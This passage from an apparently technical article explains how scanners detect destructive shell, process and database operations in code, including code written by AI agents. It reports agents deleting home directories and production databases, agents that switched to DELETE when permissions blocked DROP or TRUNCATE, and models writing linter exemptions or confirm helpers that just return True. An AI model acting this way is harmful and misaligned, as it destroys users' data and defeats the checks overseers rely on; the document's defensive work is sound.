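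The deletion was in a function that Steam used only to reinstall itself after a failed start. According to Hackaday's *How A Steam Bug Once Deleted All Of Someone’s User Data* (2024), a second unset variable triggered that function. The user who reported the bug had moved his Steam folder. bit-tech's *Steam for Linux hit by file-deletion bug* (2015) quotes him as saying he lost everything he owned on the machine, including the contents of the 3-terabyte external drive that held his backups. File permissions protected the operating system's files. GamingOnLinux's *steam has a rather silly bug and it can remove your files* (2015) shows the comment "Scary!" directly above the deletion line, so whoever wrote the line seems to have had doubts about it.

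ShellCheck's 2015 version had no rule for this. SC2115, the rule mentioned in the previous section, came later, and ShellCheck lists no exceptions to it. ShellCheck recommends the same fix, `${STEAMROOT:?}`, even when the value comes from a command that looks certain to work, because starting a process can fail when the system runs short of resources. ShellCheck's warning about unassigned variables would not have caught the Steam bug, because the script does assign `STEAMROOT` and the warning only applies to names containing a lowercase letter.

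The empty-variable rule matches a way of writing the line, so it can easily miss a bug or flag a fix. Lazarek and colleagues found that ShellCheck no longer warns if the slash moves from the `rm` line to the end of the assignment, although the script does the same damage. ShellCheck still warned when they wrapped the original deletion in a test that `STEAMROOT` is not empty, which makes it safe from this bug. An earlier paper, *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again* (Lazarek, Jung and colleagues, 2025), compares two attempted repairs that differ by a single character and that ShellCheck can't distinguish. One deletes only if the folder is *not* the root directory, and the other deletes only if it *is*.

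Developers get tired of such warnings. In a discussion quoted by Weinehall (2017), in *[PATCH 5/8] dim*, Jani Nikula proposed changes to silence the rule in a script that Linux graphics developers use. Daniel Vetter wasn't convinced, because the script would fail everywhere if those variables were unset. Nikula agreed that the top of the script already checked one of them.

A more reliable scanner has to determine whether the variable can be empty when the deletion runs. SaSh, a tool built by Lazarek and colleagues, does this with *symbolic execution*, which simulates a program using unknowns in place of actual values. When SaSh reaches `cd` in the Steam script, it splits the simulation into one branch where `cd` succeeds and `STEAMROOT` is the name of some folder, and another where `cd` fails and `STEAMROOT = ""`. At the `rm` line, it looks up a description of what `rm` deletes and uses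 a constraint solver to check whether either branch can delete a critical path such as `/*`. The failed branch can, so SaSh reports the line. With the emptiness test in place, that branch never reaches `rm`, so SaSh doesn't report the line.

The full script has 450 lines and 83 branching points before the deletion, and SaSh found the bug in 4.8 seconds. It does this by assuming that commands succeed unless the script explicitly reacts to their failure, and by searching the riskiest branches first. It also deliberately ignores some dangers, such as someone starting the script in a way that makes `STEAMROOT` equal `/home`, because a tool that warned about every such possibility would flag most uses of `rm`.

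A script can also leave a variable unset when it seems to assign it. *A shell script that deleted a database*, a post by ShellCheck's author, discusses a backup script that cost its owners a production database. Several of its lines looked like this, with the note here in translation:

```
OUT_DIR=/data/backup/mongod/tmp     // temporary folder
```

Two slashes start a comment in languages such as Java, but not in the shell. In a line such as `OUT_DIR=/tmp/out // temporary folder`, the shell treats `//` as a command and sets `OUT_DIR` for that command only. `OUT_DIR` is unset on the next line, so a later `rm -rf $OUT_DIR/*` would start deleting at the root directory. A scanner that matches the assignment with a text pattern will record the target as a temporary folder, which is worse than leaving it unknown.

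Python raises an error if code uses a variable that doesn't exist, but an empty string can still produce a dangerous path. For example, `os.environ.get("APP_DIR", "") + "/"` gives `/` when `APP_DIR` isn't set. In the running example, `cleanup("", db)` fails without deleting anything, but `cleanup(Path(""), db)` deletes the contents of the current directory, because an empty `Path` refers to that directory.

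### How the target changes the class

Liu and colleagues turn the resolved paths into a score. Each path *p* in a command *c* has a sensitivity set by policy, and the command either reads or writes. A function γ combines the two, and the highest result counts:

score(*c*) = max over *p* in *c* of γ(access, sensitivity(*p*)).

Reading `/etc/os-release`, a file that identifies the operating system, scores low, while adding a line to `/etc/profile`, which runs when users log in, scores high. When a command has several targets, it matters that the scanner takes the maximum score. Docker, which offers sandboxes for coding agents, describes a December 2025 case in which Claude Code was asked to clean up an old repository and ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three targets were ordinary project folders, but the fourth was the user's home directory, so an average score would have made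 the command look mostly harmless.

As the first section noted, deleting a build directory is usually compensable. A home directory holds documents, keys and uncommitted work, and losing them is irreversible without a copy. In the December case, the user could not recover the files because the laptop's solid-state drive had already cleared the freed space. In another case Docker describes, an agent deleted 15 years of family photographs, and the owner recovered them only because Apple's cloud service had kept them for 30 days. A scanner could not have detected that copy from the deletion command.

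For an ordinary user, deleting a system path such as `/usr` can be less serious than deleting a home directory, because the operating system blocks most of these deletions and reinstalling it restores the files. A user quoted by Docker reported that an agent had run `rm -rf` from the root directory. The log was full of "Permission denied" messages for `/bin`, `/boot` and `/etc`, but every file the user owned was gone. A command run with administrator rights can delete the system files too, and the machine may then no longer start. A scanner should therefore raise the class of a system path when it finds `sudo`, which runs a command as administrator, in front of the deletion.

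### Whether regenerable files count

Developers routinely delete build folders, and scanners differ on whether that counts as destructive. The rule texts in Beno count any `rm` as a permanent deletion, even if it targets `node_modules` (downloaded JavaScript libraries) or `dist` (build output) and a comment calls the folder safe or generated. One version adds that an earlier backup makes no difference. Dry runs and moving files to the trash don't count. The recommended default is to block any match. *The blast radius principle* is far less strict, saying that a command whose worst case is one build directory "deserves a glance".

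The strict rule has the advantage that a scanner can apply it from the text alone. The name `dist` doesn't show that a folder is safe to delete, because the folder may contain the only copy of an old release or be a link to somewhere else. Git's list of ignored files doesn't show what is safe to delete either, because developers use it both for build output and for local files containing passwords, which no build will recreate. The drawback is that the rule often interrupts people over harmless deletions, and people who see too many prompts start approving them without reading.

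Separating recognition from the verdict resolves part of the disagreement. Beno's rules describe what an action does, and separate policy code decides whether to allow it. Similarly, a scanner can record `rm -rf dist` as a critical operation with a probably regenerable target, and a team can choose to allow such operations. If the recognition rule excludes `dist`, nobody can make that choice later, and the scanner will miss the deletion even when `dist` is a link.

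### Requests to stop and forced kills

Stopping a process deletes no files directly, so deletion rules tend to miss it. One of Beno's texts explicitly excludes stopping a service from what counts as permanent deletion. Under that text, the first two operations in `cleanup` match, but the `pkill` line doesn't. A scanner needs a separate set of rules for processes to catch all three.

On Unix systems, programs stop each other by sending *signals*, which are numbered messages. `SIGTERM` (15) is a request to terminate. The process can ignore it, or catch it and finish its current job and save its data before exiting. `SIGKILL` (9) makes the operating system end the process at once, and no program can catch or ignore it.

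| Effect | Shell | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Request to terminate | `kill 4121`, `pkill worker` | `os.kill(pid, signal.SIGTERM)` |
| Forced kill | `kill -9 4121`, `docker kill web` | `os.kill(pid, signal.SIGKILL)` |
| Request, then forced kill after a wait | `systemctl stop web`, `docker stop web` | `terminate()`, `wait()`, then `kill()` |
| Check only | `kill -0 4121` | `os.kill(pid, 0)` |

The commands in the third row give programs a chance to finish before killing them. `docker stop`, which stops a container (a program running in its own isolated environment), waits ten seconds by default before killing it. `systemctl stop`, the usual command for stopping services on Linux, typically waits 90 seconds. `docker rm -f` belongs to both rule families because it kills the container and deletes any files the program wrote inside it rather than to separate storage.

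A forced kill loses whatever existed only in the program's memory, including half-finished jobs, unsaved documents and output not yet passed to the operating system. Data already passed on normally survives. The process may also leave behind a half-rewritten file or a lock file that prevents it from restarting. Databases are designed to handle sudden stops and repair themselves from a log when they next start, but most scripts have no such recovery mechanism.

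`SIGTERM` (signal 15) is gentler than `SIGKILL` (signal 9) only if the receiving program handles it. A Python program without a `SIGTERM` handler ends immediately and skips its `finally` blocks, where programmers usually put clean-up code, so the two signals do about the same damage. If the program's source is part of the project, a scanner can search it for a handler.

Programs often call `os.kill(pid, 0)` to check whether another process is still running. Given signal 0, the operating system sends nothing and checks only whether the process exists and whether the caller would be allowed to signal it. A rule that flags every `os.kill` therefore raises false alarms on these calls. The rule can exempt calls whose second argument is the constant 0, but the exemption should not apply on Windows, where Python uses 0 for the Ctrl+C event, which can interrupt the process.

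When the zero is the process number, as in `os.kill(0, 15)`, the call asks every process in the caller's own group to terminate, including the caller. A process number of -1 sends the signal to nearly every process the user is allowed to signal. Some code uses -1 to mean "not found", and passing that value to `os.kill` can terminate unrelated processes, much as the empty variable caused Steam users' files to be deleted.

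### Hitting the wrong process

A process number identifies a process only while it is running. Many programs write their number to a file when they start, so that a script can later run `kill $(cat worker.pid)`. If the worker has since crashed, the system may have given its number to another process, and the script will stop that process instead. Checking with signal 0 first doesn't prevent this, because it only confirms that some process has the number.

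The risk is much smaller when a program stops a process it started. On Unix, the system doesn't reuse a child's process ID until the parent has collected the child's exit status, and Python's `Popen` objects track whether this has happened. A scanner can therefore treat `proc.terminate()` as lower risk if the same program created `proc`, and killing a process by an ID read from a file as higher risk. Linux also offers handles that only ever refer to one process, which Python programs can open with `os.pidfd_open`. The program still has to confirm that it opened the handle on the right process.

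Selecting processes by name avoids stale process IDs, but it can select too many. `pkill worker` matches any process whose name contains `worker`, including `coworker-chat`. The `-x` option requires the whole name to match. With `-f`, folder names and arguments can match too.

The last line of `cleanup` runs `pkill -f worker`, which could close a text editor by accident, as the first section mentioned. It can also stop the program that contains it. If somebody starts the clean-up with `python /srv/worker/cleanup.py`, the folder name matches `worker`, so `pkill` sends the program a request to terminate. The same can happen to a coding agent launched with the instruction "restart the worker" on its command line.

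From the text, a scanner can detect that this line requests termination rather than forcing it, that the pattern is one common word with nothing to mark where a match must begin or end, and that no `-u` option limits the match to one user's processes. Permissions protect other users' processes if an ordinary user runs the code, but not if an administrator does. These facts justify flagging the line and suggest a fix, such as `systemctl stop` with the service name if the workers run as a service.

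The text of a command such as `pkill -f worker` doesn't show which processes it will match. A scanner can list them just before execution by running `pgrep -af worker`, which uses the same matching rules and prints each command line. If the list contains three workers and a text editor, a person can spot the problem before the command kills the editor.

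## How are destructive database changes recognised?

Once the scanner has extracted the string `DELETE FROM sessions` from the running example, an SQL parser can turn it into a small tree:

```
Delete
  table: sessions
  where: none
```

The type of statement and the presence of a `WHERE` clause are enough to sort the common cases:

| Statement | What it destroys | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| `DROP TABLE sessions` | Every row and the table's definition | Nothing |
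| `TRUNCATE TABLE sessions` | Every row | An empty table |
| `ALTER TABLE sessions DROP COLUMN ip` | One value in every row | The other columns |
| `DELETE FROM sessions` | Every row | An empty table |
| `DELETE FROM sessions WHERE user_id = 7` | The matching rows | All other rows |
| `UPDATE sessions SET ip = NULL` | The old value in every row | The same number of rows |

MySQL's manual page *DROP TABLE Statement* says that dropping a table also deletes its triggers, which are small programs that run when the table's data changes. Dropping a column is hard to undo too. PostgreSQL only hides the column from queries, but according to *drop-column (US001)*, the documentation for a PostgreSQL linter rule, even someone who recovers all the data can't restore the table to exactly its earlier form.

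A parser avoids several mistakes that text patterns make with these statements. A search for `DROP` matches `ALTER TABLE sessions DROP CONSTRAINT one_per_user`, which removes a rule about the data but deletes no data. `ALTER TABLE sessions DROP ip` deletes a column, but a search for `DROP COLUMN` misses it because the word `COLUMN` is optional in PostgreSQL and MySQL. Redgate's migration tool Flyway used regular expressions to find `DROP TABLE`, `TRUNCATE` and `DROP COLUMN` until version 12, which replaced them with rules for SQLFluff, a linter that parses SQL.

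The parser also shows which statement a `WHERE` clause belongs to:

```sql
WITH idle AS (SELECT id FROM users WHERE active = false)
DELETE FROM sessions;
```

This code contains both `DELETE` and `WHERE`, but the condition applies only to the `SELECT`. The second line deletes every session.

Some statements affect tables they don't name. In PostgreSQL, `TRUNCATE users CASCADE` also empties every table that refers to `users`, and every table that refers to those. The eslint-plugin-postgresql rule *postgresql/no-truncate-cascade* flags this form but lists plain `TRUNCATE users` as correct, so a team relying on that rule alone would get no warning about a statement that empties only `users`. An ordinary `DELETE` can also remove rows from other tables if their definitions specify `ON DELETE CASCADE`, and then the `DELETE` statement itself contains no `CASCADE` for a scanner to find.

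### Why a WHERE clause proves little

`DELETE FROM sessions WHERE 1 = 1` deletes every row. Programmers may innocently use `1 = 1` as a starting condition, so that code can add each optional filter with `AND`. If the user chooses no filters, the condition matches every row in the table.

A scanner can evaluate a condition that contains only constants, but others are true of every row only because of what the table holds. Bytebase's *ERROR 1175*, a help page from a company that makes database tools, suggests replacing an `UPDATE` that has no `WHERE` clause with this one, which it labels safe:

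```sql
UPDATE customers SET status = 'inactive' WHERE customer_id > 0;
```

Customer numbers usually count up from 1, so this still marks every customer inactive.

A condition can also select every row because of a slip that even a careful reader may miss:

```sql
DELETE FROM sessions
WHERE user_id IN (SELECT user_id FROM banned);
```

The statement `DELETE FROM sessions WHERE user_id IN (SELECT user_id FROM banned)` is meant to delete only the sessions of banned users. If the column in `banned` is actually named `id`, SQL doesn't report an error. The inner `user_id` then refers to the column in `sessions`, so each session's user is compared with itself. As long as `banned` has at least one row, the statement deletes every session that belongs to a user. A scanner needs the definitions of both tables to detect this.

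A missing `WHERE` is therefore a good reason to flag a statement, but having one doesn't show that the statement is safe. Bytebase's *Review Rules* lists "Require WHERE" and "Limit affected rows" as separate checks, and the second needs information from the database. Just before execution, a scanner with read access can run `SELECT count(*)` with the same condition and compare the result with the table's size.

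### MySQL's safe-updates mode

MySQL can enforce a rule of this kind itself. If somebody starts its command-line client with `--safe-updates`, or with the equivalent option `--i-am-a-dummy`, the client sends the server this statement when it connects:

```sql
SET sql_safe_updates=1, sql_select_limit=1000, max_join_size=1000000;
```

The last two settings limit large queries. According to MySQL's manual, the first setting makes the server refuse an `UPDATE` or `DELETE` unless its `WHERE` clause restricts a key column or the statement has a `LIMIT`. A key column is indexed, so the server can use it to find rows without reading the whole table.

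Code quoted in MySQL's *Bug #91080 sql_safe_updates behaves inconsistently between delete and select* shows that the server checks whether a statement can use an index, not how many rows it would change. This lets through `WHERE customer_id > 0` and a `DELETE` with a limit of a million rows. It can also block a narrow change. If `c1` is an indexed text column, `WHERE c1 = 2222` may match a single row, but the server refuses the statement because comparing text with a number prevents it from using the index.

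Safe-updates mode has no rule against `DROP TABLE` or `TRUNCATE`. It also applies to each connection separately, so a Python program that opens its own connection isn't protected unless something turns the setting on there too. A program can turn the mode off with `SET SQL_SAFE_UPDATES = 0`, which is the first remedy on Bytebase's help page. A scanner should flag that statement in generated code.

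If the setting were on for the connection passed to `cleanup`, the server would reject the `DELETE` and Python would raise an error before reaching `pkill`. The log directory would already be gone, because `rmtree` runs first.

### Object-relational mappers

Many programs contain no SQL for a parser to read. They use an *object-relational mapper*, a library that presents database rows as objects and generates the SQL when the program runs.

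| Framework | Call | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Django (Python) | `Session.objects.all().delete()` | Deletes every row |
| SQLAlchemy (Python) | `Base.metadata.drop_all(engine)` | Drops every table that the program has defined there |
| Rails (Ruby) | `User.update_all(status: "inactive")` | Overwrites a value in every row |
| Prisma (JavaScript) | `prisma.session.deleteMany()` | Deletes every row |

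Each object-relational mapper needs its own rules, and these can't rely on method names alone, because `delete` may also remove a cache entry or send a web request. The scanner also has to identify a class such as `Session` as a database model, usually from its definition or import.

Programs often build a query over several lines, so the equivalent of the `WHERE` clause may be present on only some paths:

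```python
rows = Session.objects.all()
if user:
    rows = rows.filter(user=user)
rows.delete()
```

When `user` is `None`, Python skips the filter and Django deletes everyone's sessions. A rule that looks for `.filter(` would wrongly treat this code as limited to one user, but data-flow analysis can show that an unfiltered query also reaches `delete`. Prisma can drop a filter even when the code has no branch, because it has traditionally ignored filters whose value is `undefined`. As a result, `deleteMany({ where: { userId } })` deletes every row if `userId` was never set. The empty shell variable in the Steam script widened a deletion in the same way.

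### Migration files and reset commands

A *migration* is a file that describes one change to a database's structure. The framework runs it once on each copy of the database, from a developer's laptop to the live system. Here is the main part of a migration in Ruby on Rails:

```ruby
def change
  add_column :users, :phone, :string
end
```

A Rails migration that only adds a phone number column contains nothing destructive for a scanner to find. But Rails can automatically reverse `add_column`, and rolling back the migration deletes any phone numbers users have entered since it ran. The scanner therefore also needs a rule for the rollback command, which Ruby on Rails documents as `bin/rails db:rollback STEP=2` for undoing the last two migrations.

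Rolling back a migration doesn't restore the data it deleted. If the migration dropped a column, the rollback can create the column again, but the column will be empty.

A migration that creates a table can also delete one. `create_table :users, force: true` drops any existing `users` table first. Models may well produce this line when a migration fails because the table already exists, since it makes the error go away.

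Reset commands delete data without naming a table. Django's `python manage.py flush` empties every table. `bin/rails db:reset`, `npx prisma migrate reset` and Laravel's `php artisan migrate:fresh` delete the existing tables and rebuild them. Developers use these commands every day on test data. They act on whichever database the project's settings point to, often through an environment variable, so the scanner can recognise the operation from the text but can't tell which database it will affect.

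### What migration linters check

Several tools check migrations for dangerous operations, but most define danger differently from a scanner for destructive operations. In Strong Migrations, a Ruby library that inspects migrations as developers run them, an operation counts as dangerous if it blocks reads or writes for more than a few seconds or is likely to cause application errors.

The tool's list of checks includes removing a column because a running Rails application caches the old columns and may fail if one is removed. The recommended procedure is to make the application ignore the column, deploy that change, and then remove the column inside a `safety_assured` block. This prevents the errors but still deletes the column's contents. The list has no entry for `drop_table`.

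Strong Migrations can't inspect raw SQL run through `execute`, so it stops every migration that contains such a call until the developer wraps the call in `safety_assured`. It doesn't detect dangerous bulk updates with `update_all`, and by default it checks nothing during a rollback.

Squawk reads SQL migrations for PostgreSQL, and its stated purpose is to prevent unexpected downtime and encourage good practice. It has rules against dropping tables, columns and databases, mainly because programs that still use them would break. A team can also use these rules to find statements that would delete data, as long as it ignores Squawk's advice about when a drop is acceptable, because a table that no program uses can still hold the only copy of some records.

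Both tools let developers turn off their checks within a migration. In Squawk, the comment `-- squawk-ignore-file` turns off every rule for that file. These exemptions are meant for developers who have considered the risk. A model can write `safety_assured` or an ignore comment as easily as the operation, and its training data probably includes many examples of the two together. When scanning generated code, a tool should therefore report the exemption along with the operation.

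The linter also checks only the files it is given. CodeRabbit's *Squawk*, which documents how that code-review service uses the tool, says the linter runs only on changed SQL files in migration directories. It would miss the `DELETE` in `cleanup`, or the same statement in `scripts/purge.sql`.

Atlas is a tool for managing database structure. When a migration drops a column and a table, its linter lists both drops under "destructive changes" and again under "backward incompatible changes". Excellent Migrations, a linter for the language Elixir, also flags row deletions and updates as dangerous. Detecting an operation doesn't always stop it. Liquibase's *ChangeDropTableWarn* check is on by default, but its default exit code is 0, which automated jobs treat as success.

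### Transactions

A *transaction* is a group of statements that the database either keeps together, on `COMMIT`, or discards together, on `ROLLBACK`. The effect of a rollback depends on which database runs the code:

```sql
BEGIN;
DROP TABLE orders;
ROLLBACK;
```

If a program drops a table inside a transaction and then rolls back, PostgreSQL restores the table but MySQL does not. The MySQL manual lists `DROP TABLE`, `ALTER TABLE` and `TRUNCATE TABLE` among the statements that end any open transaction, as if the program had issued a `COMMIT` first. `DELETE` and `UPDATE` are not on that list.

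| Statement before `ROLLBACK` | PostgreSQL | SQLite | MySQL and MariaDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| `DELETE` | Undone | Undone | Undone |
| `DROP TABLE` | Undone | Undone | Permanent |
| `TRUNCATE` | Undone | No such statement | Permanent |

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, confirmed the first two rows by running the statements on all four databases.

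An implicit commit also makes earlier statements permanent:

```sql
START TRANSACTION;
DELETE FROM sessions;
CREATE INDEX by_user ON orders (user_id);
ROLLBACK;
```

On MySQL, creating an index deletes no data itself but commits any earlier deletion in the same transaction, so a later `ROLLBACK` cannot undo it. A scanner that finds a `ROLLBACK` must therefore check which database the program uses and which statements run between the deletion and the `ROLLBACK`. The name of the connection library or an address beginning with `postgresql://` often identifies the database. If neither is available, the scanner should treat the change as permanent.

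### Whether cleanup commits its deletion

`cleanup` contains no `COMMIT`. If `db` is a connection from Python's built-in `sqlite3` module with default settings, the module opens a transaction before the `DELETE`. SQLite discards the deletion if the program closes the connection without calling `db.commit()`, so the logs are gone and the workers have stopped, but every session is still in the table. The same happens if `pkill -f worker` kills the clean-up program itself before it commits.

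The missing commit is more likely a bug than a safeguard. `cleanup` receives its connection from its caller, and if the caller later commits an unrelated change on that connection, it commits the deletion too. A caller that calls the function inside `with db:` commits automatically when the block ends without an error. If the caller opened the connection with `isolation_level=None`, each statement takes effect immediately and can't be rolled back.

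Someone may later notice that old sessions aren't disappearing and add `db.commit()`. That change makes the deletion permanent, but a scanner that reads only the changed lines will pass it because they contain no critical operation. The scanner should have flagged the `DELETE` when it first appeared, whether or not it could find a commit.

### What decides the damage

Kaya and colleagues asked whether the damage from an agent's mistake depends mostly on the model, the protections around the database, or the database itself. They preregistered their design and used an invented online shop with production and staging data. They marked every fiftieth production record as under legal hold and measured damage by whether these protected rows survived intact.

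In the first experiment, a script applied 22 typical mistakes to PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite, without any AI model. With full permissions and no backup, the rolled-back `DROP TABLE` was the only one of the 21 comparable mistakes whose outcome differed between databases. Once committed, mass deletions and mass updates were as permanent as dropped tables on all four. There is therefore no reason for a scanner for these databases to rank a `DELETE` without a `WHERE` clause below a `DROP TABLE`.

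The first experiment also tested a list of forbidden text patterns, which resembles a simple scanner. Each mistake on each database counted as one case. The stronger version of the list prevented all 12 cases of dropped objects and all six mass updates, but only six of the 12 mass deletions. It also missed a change to a narrower column type, which can destroy data without using the word `DROP`. The same people wrote the patterns and the mistakes in the same week, so the perfect scores are weak evidence and the failures are more informative.

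In one of these failures, a clean-up meant for staging ran on production. The patterns stopped none of the three cases, because the statement was an ordinary deletion. A scanner also has to identify which database the code connects to. The command filter described in *Destructive action coverage* (grith, 2026) looks for addresses of managed cloud databases and for words such as `prod`, which it matches as whole words so that `product` doesn't count. It sends an ordinary `DROP TABLE` to a person for review and denies one aimed at production. This works for a shell command that includes the server's address, but in `cleanup` the address is set wherever the program created `db`.

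The second experiment put AI agents in charge. Kaya and colleagues gave six small open-weight models tasks such as freeing disk space or clearing out staging, on nine database systems, for 9,468 trials in total. They counted the trials that ended with a permanent loss of protected rows. Of the nine systems, only Cassandra and ClickHouse can undo some losses without preparation, so Kaya and colleagues later replayed the damaging statements on those two and tried their recovery features. These are some of the results for the four main models with full permissions and no prepared backup:

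| System | Loss before recovery | Permanent loss | Permanent loss of original rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 14.4% | 0% | 0% |
| ClickHouse | 15.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 13.7% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 15.3% | 7.2% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 13.2% | 11.1% |

The last column leaves out trials in which the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table. Those trials accounted for more than half of all permanent losses. In most of them, the agent was following an instruction to remove everything that wasn't on a list, and the backup wasn't on the list. A scanner could have used the table's name, `orders_backup`, to flag the deletion.

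Cassandra did so well because it takes a snapshot before it truncates or drops a table. It takes no snapshot before a row update. When Kaya and colleagues included trials with restricted permissions, the one permanent loss on Cassandra came from an `UPDATE`, so a scanner that always ranked `TRUNCATE` as more dangerous than `UPDATE` would get the order wrong for Cassandra. ClickHouse can restore a dropped table for 480 seconds by default. The recovery test ran within seconds, so someone who noticed the loss after that period would do worse than the results table suggests.

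In Valkey, a key–value store, the command `FLUSHDB` empties whichever numbered database the connection is using. In 23 of the 57 Valkey trials with permanent loss, the agent meant to empty staging but hadn't switched away from database 0, which held production. The command is the same in either case, so a scanner has to check earlier commands on the same connection to tell which database will be emptied.

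When restricted permissions blocked a `TRUNCATE` or `DROP TABLE` in the disk-space task, agents sometimes used `DELETE` to remove rows from the same table, in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. A scanner that blocks only the most obviously destructive statements may well lead an agent to use a less conspicuous one.

The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of database, with permanent losses ranging from 3.0% to 16.8% of trials. These rates can't be assumed to hold for commercial coding agents, which the study didn't test. The largest model it tested had 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion were active at a time. The trials also repeated a small number of tasks, and some results depended on the setup, such as keeping Valkey's production data in database 0.

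Kaya and colleagues used pattern matching to count attempts at damage, searching the agents' statements for deletions and updates. The search flagged 90% of the trials in a control task where agents were asked to make a small, specific deletion, and it missed MongoDB's `deleteMany`.

The study covers only statements that reach a database engine. At DataTalks.Club in February 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database by running `terraform destroy` with an outdated record of the company's servers. As in the PocketOS incident, there was no SQL to parse, so a scanner would have needed a rule for cloud commands to detect the deletion.

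## How does a scanner check for confirmation prompts, backups and error handling?

The cheapest test for safeguards is a word search. When a file contains a critical operation, the scanner looks for "confirm", "backup" and "try" anywhere in the same file and drops the alarm if it finds them. This version of the running example contains all three words:

```python
def cleanup(log_dir, db, confirm=True):
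    # Ops keeps a backup of everything here.
    try:
        shutil.rmtree(log_dir)
        db.execute("DELETE FROM sessions")
        subprocess.run(["pkill", "-f", "worker"])
    except Exception:
        pass
```

The function never reads the parameter `confirm`, the backup exists only in a comment, and the `try` block just hides errors, so none of them protects anything. If `rmtree` fails, the next two lines are skipped with or without the `try` block, but without it somebody would see the error message. The search also finds "try" inside "retry" and "country", and it misses a real prompt worded "Are you sure?".

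Ignoring comments helps a little. *SPLASH* (Rahman, Akil and colleagues, 2026) blanks out every comment before a language model reviews generated code, because the model could otherwise rely on a developer's claim, such as "prevent path traversal", instead of checking the code.

Convincing code can mislead a language model too. *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in how a business-intelligence platform deletes users' personal access tokens, which are keys to its API. Before deleting a token, the program uses a permission library to check that the user is allowed to delete it, and stops if not. But the program gives the library the current user's identity as the token's owner, instead of the recorded owner, so the check passes for everyone. Any logged-in user who knows the identifier of another user's token can delete it. The language model that Yang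 and colleagues used found no flaw in this code. When asked whether anything restricted the deletion, it cited the permission check.

FLINT is a tool that looks for missing permission checks in web applications. It uses a language model to suggest where the checks are, but counts a suggested check only after a separate program has verified it in the code. A scanner for destructive operations can use the same rule and treat each operation as unprotected until it has verified a safeguard.

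### Confirmation prompts

Here is `cleanup` with a working prompt, backup and error handler:

```python
import shutil, subprocess
from pathlib import Path

def cleanup(log_dir, db, backup_dir):
    if Path(backup_dir).resolve().is_relative_to(Path(log_dir).resolve()):
        raise ValueError("The backup would be inside the deleted folder")
    answer = input(f"Confirm: delete {log_dir} and all sessions, stop workers? ")
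    if answer != "yes":
        return
    try:
        shutil.copytree(log_dir, backup_dir)
        db.execute("CREATE TABLE sessions_backup AS SELECT * FROM sessions")
    except Exception as error:
        print("Backup failed, nothing deleted:", error)
        return
    shutil.rmtree(log_dir)
    db.execute("DELETE FROM sessions")
    subprocess.run(["pkill", "-f", "worker"])
```

The prompt has to *dominate* each critical operation, meaning that every path through the program to the operation passes the prompt first. To test this, the scanner builds a control-flow graph, which has a node for each step of the program and an arrow wherever one step can follow another. It then calculates Dom(*n*), the set of steps that dominate step *n*, from the steps *p* that lead directly to *n*:

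Dom(start) = {start},  Dom(*n*) = {*n*} ∪ ⋂ₚ Dom(*p*).

A step dominates *n* if it is *n* itself or if it dominates every step that leads directly to *n*. Code with loops requires repeated passes, as in constant propagation.

A program can always ask and still ignore the answer. Suppose the first `return` were `print("Cancelled")` instead. Leave out the path check and the backup, and call the test of the answer *T*, its two outcomes *Yes* and *No*, the message *C* and the deletion *D*. Both *Yes* and *C* now lead to *D*, so

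Dom(*D*) = {*D*} ∪ (Dom(*Yes*) ∩ Dom(*C*)) = {start, *T*, *D*}.

A scanner has to check that the approving outcome of a confirmation prompt dominates the destructive operation, meaning that every path to the operation passes through that outcome. Suppose a program asks for confirmation before deleting logs and prints "Cancelled" if the user answers *No*, but has no `return` after the message. It then deletes the logs anyway, so the test dominates the deletion but the outcome *Yes* doesn't. Adding `return` makes *No* exit the function, and *Yes* then dominates the deletion too.

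CodeQL has a built-in relation that a scanner can use to check whether a destructive operation depends on the answer to a confirmation prompt. According to GitHub's *CodeQL library for C/C++*, a guard "controls" a block of code if running the block implies that the guard had a particular outcome. The relation also uses logical reasoning beyond dominance, which matters when a program stores the user's answer in a variable and tests the variable later.

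The same test catches a common bypass. If the deletion is guarded by `if force or answer == "yes":`, the program can reach it without a "yes" whenever `force` is true. FLINT treats such conditions similarly. It disregards a check if the person making the request controls the alternative condition, but not if the alternative is reserved for administrators.

Many programs put the confirmation prompt in a helper function, as in `if confirm("Delete?"):`. The scanner has to read the helper's body, which may contain only `return True` because a developer or a model might have written it that way to make automated tests pass. The prompt should also name what the code will delete. If it shows the value of `log_dir` and the program then changes `log_dir` before calling `rmtree`, the program will delete a directory the user didn't approve.

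Yang and colleagues measured how much the position of a check matters. They collected 69 pairs of web-application functions, each pair containing a version with a known permission flaw and a repaired version. FLINT flagged 61 of the flawed versions, but only 49 when it accepted a valid check anywhere in the code. In the 12 it then missed, a check existed but came after the operation, on another branch, or behind an alternative that the attacker could choose. The stricter analysis also raised more false alarms, flagging 27.2% of repaired versions, averaged over the projects, compared with 17.1% for the looser one.

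### Backups

A backup has to meet four conditions: it must finish before the deletion, cover the same target, succeed, and survive the deletion.

The scanner can use dominance to check that the backup runs before the deletion. To check that both act on the same data, it has to compare where their values come from, since two variables may hold the same path and one variable may hold different paths at different times. In the working version, `copytree` and `rmtree` both receive the parameter `log_dir`, and nothing changes it in between. The `sessions` table needs a separate backup, because a copy of the logs can't restore its rows. `CREATE TABLE ... AS` copies only the rows and basic column definitions. That is enough to recover from a `DELETE` but not from a `DROP TABLE`, which also removes indexes and constraints.

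The copy fails to survive in this variant, which adds one line to the `try` block:

```python
        backup_dir = f"{log_dir}/backup"
        shutil.copytree(log_dir, backup_dir)
```

The copy succeeds, but `rmtree` then deletes the backup along with the logs. PocketOS lost its volume backups in a similar way. The path check at the top of the function doesn't help, because it tested the old value of `backup_dir`. A scanner has to confirm that a check and the operation it protects use the same value and run in the right order.

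A backup is also lost if the code saves it in a folder created with `tempfile.TemporaryDirectory()` in a `with` statement, because Python deletes that folder when the block ends.

In shell scripts, success is harder to establish than it looks:

```
mysqldump shop sessions | gzip > sessions.gz && mysql shop -e "DELETE FROM sessions"
```

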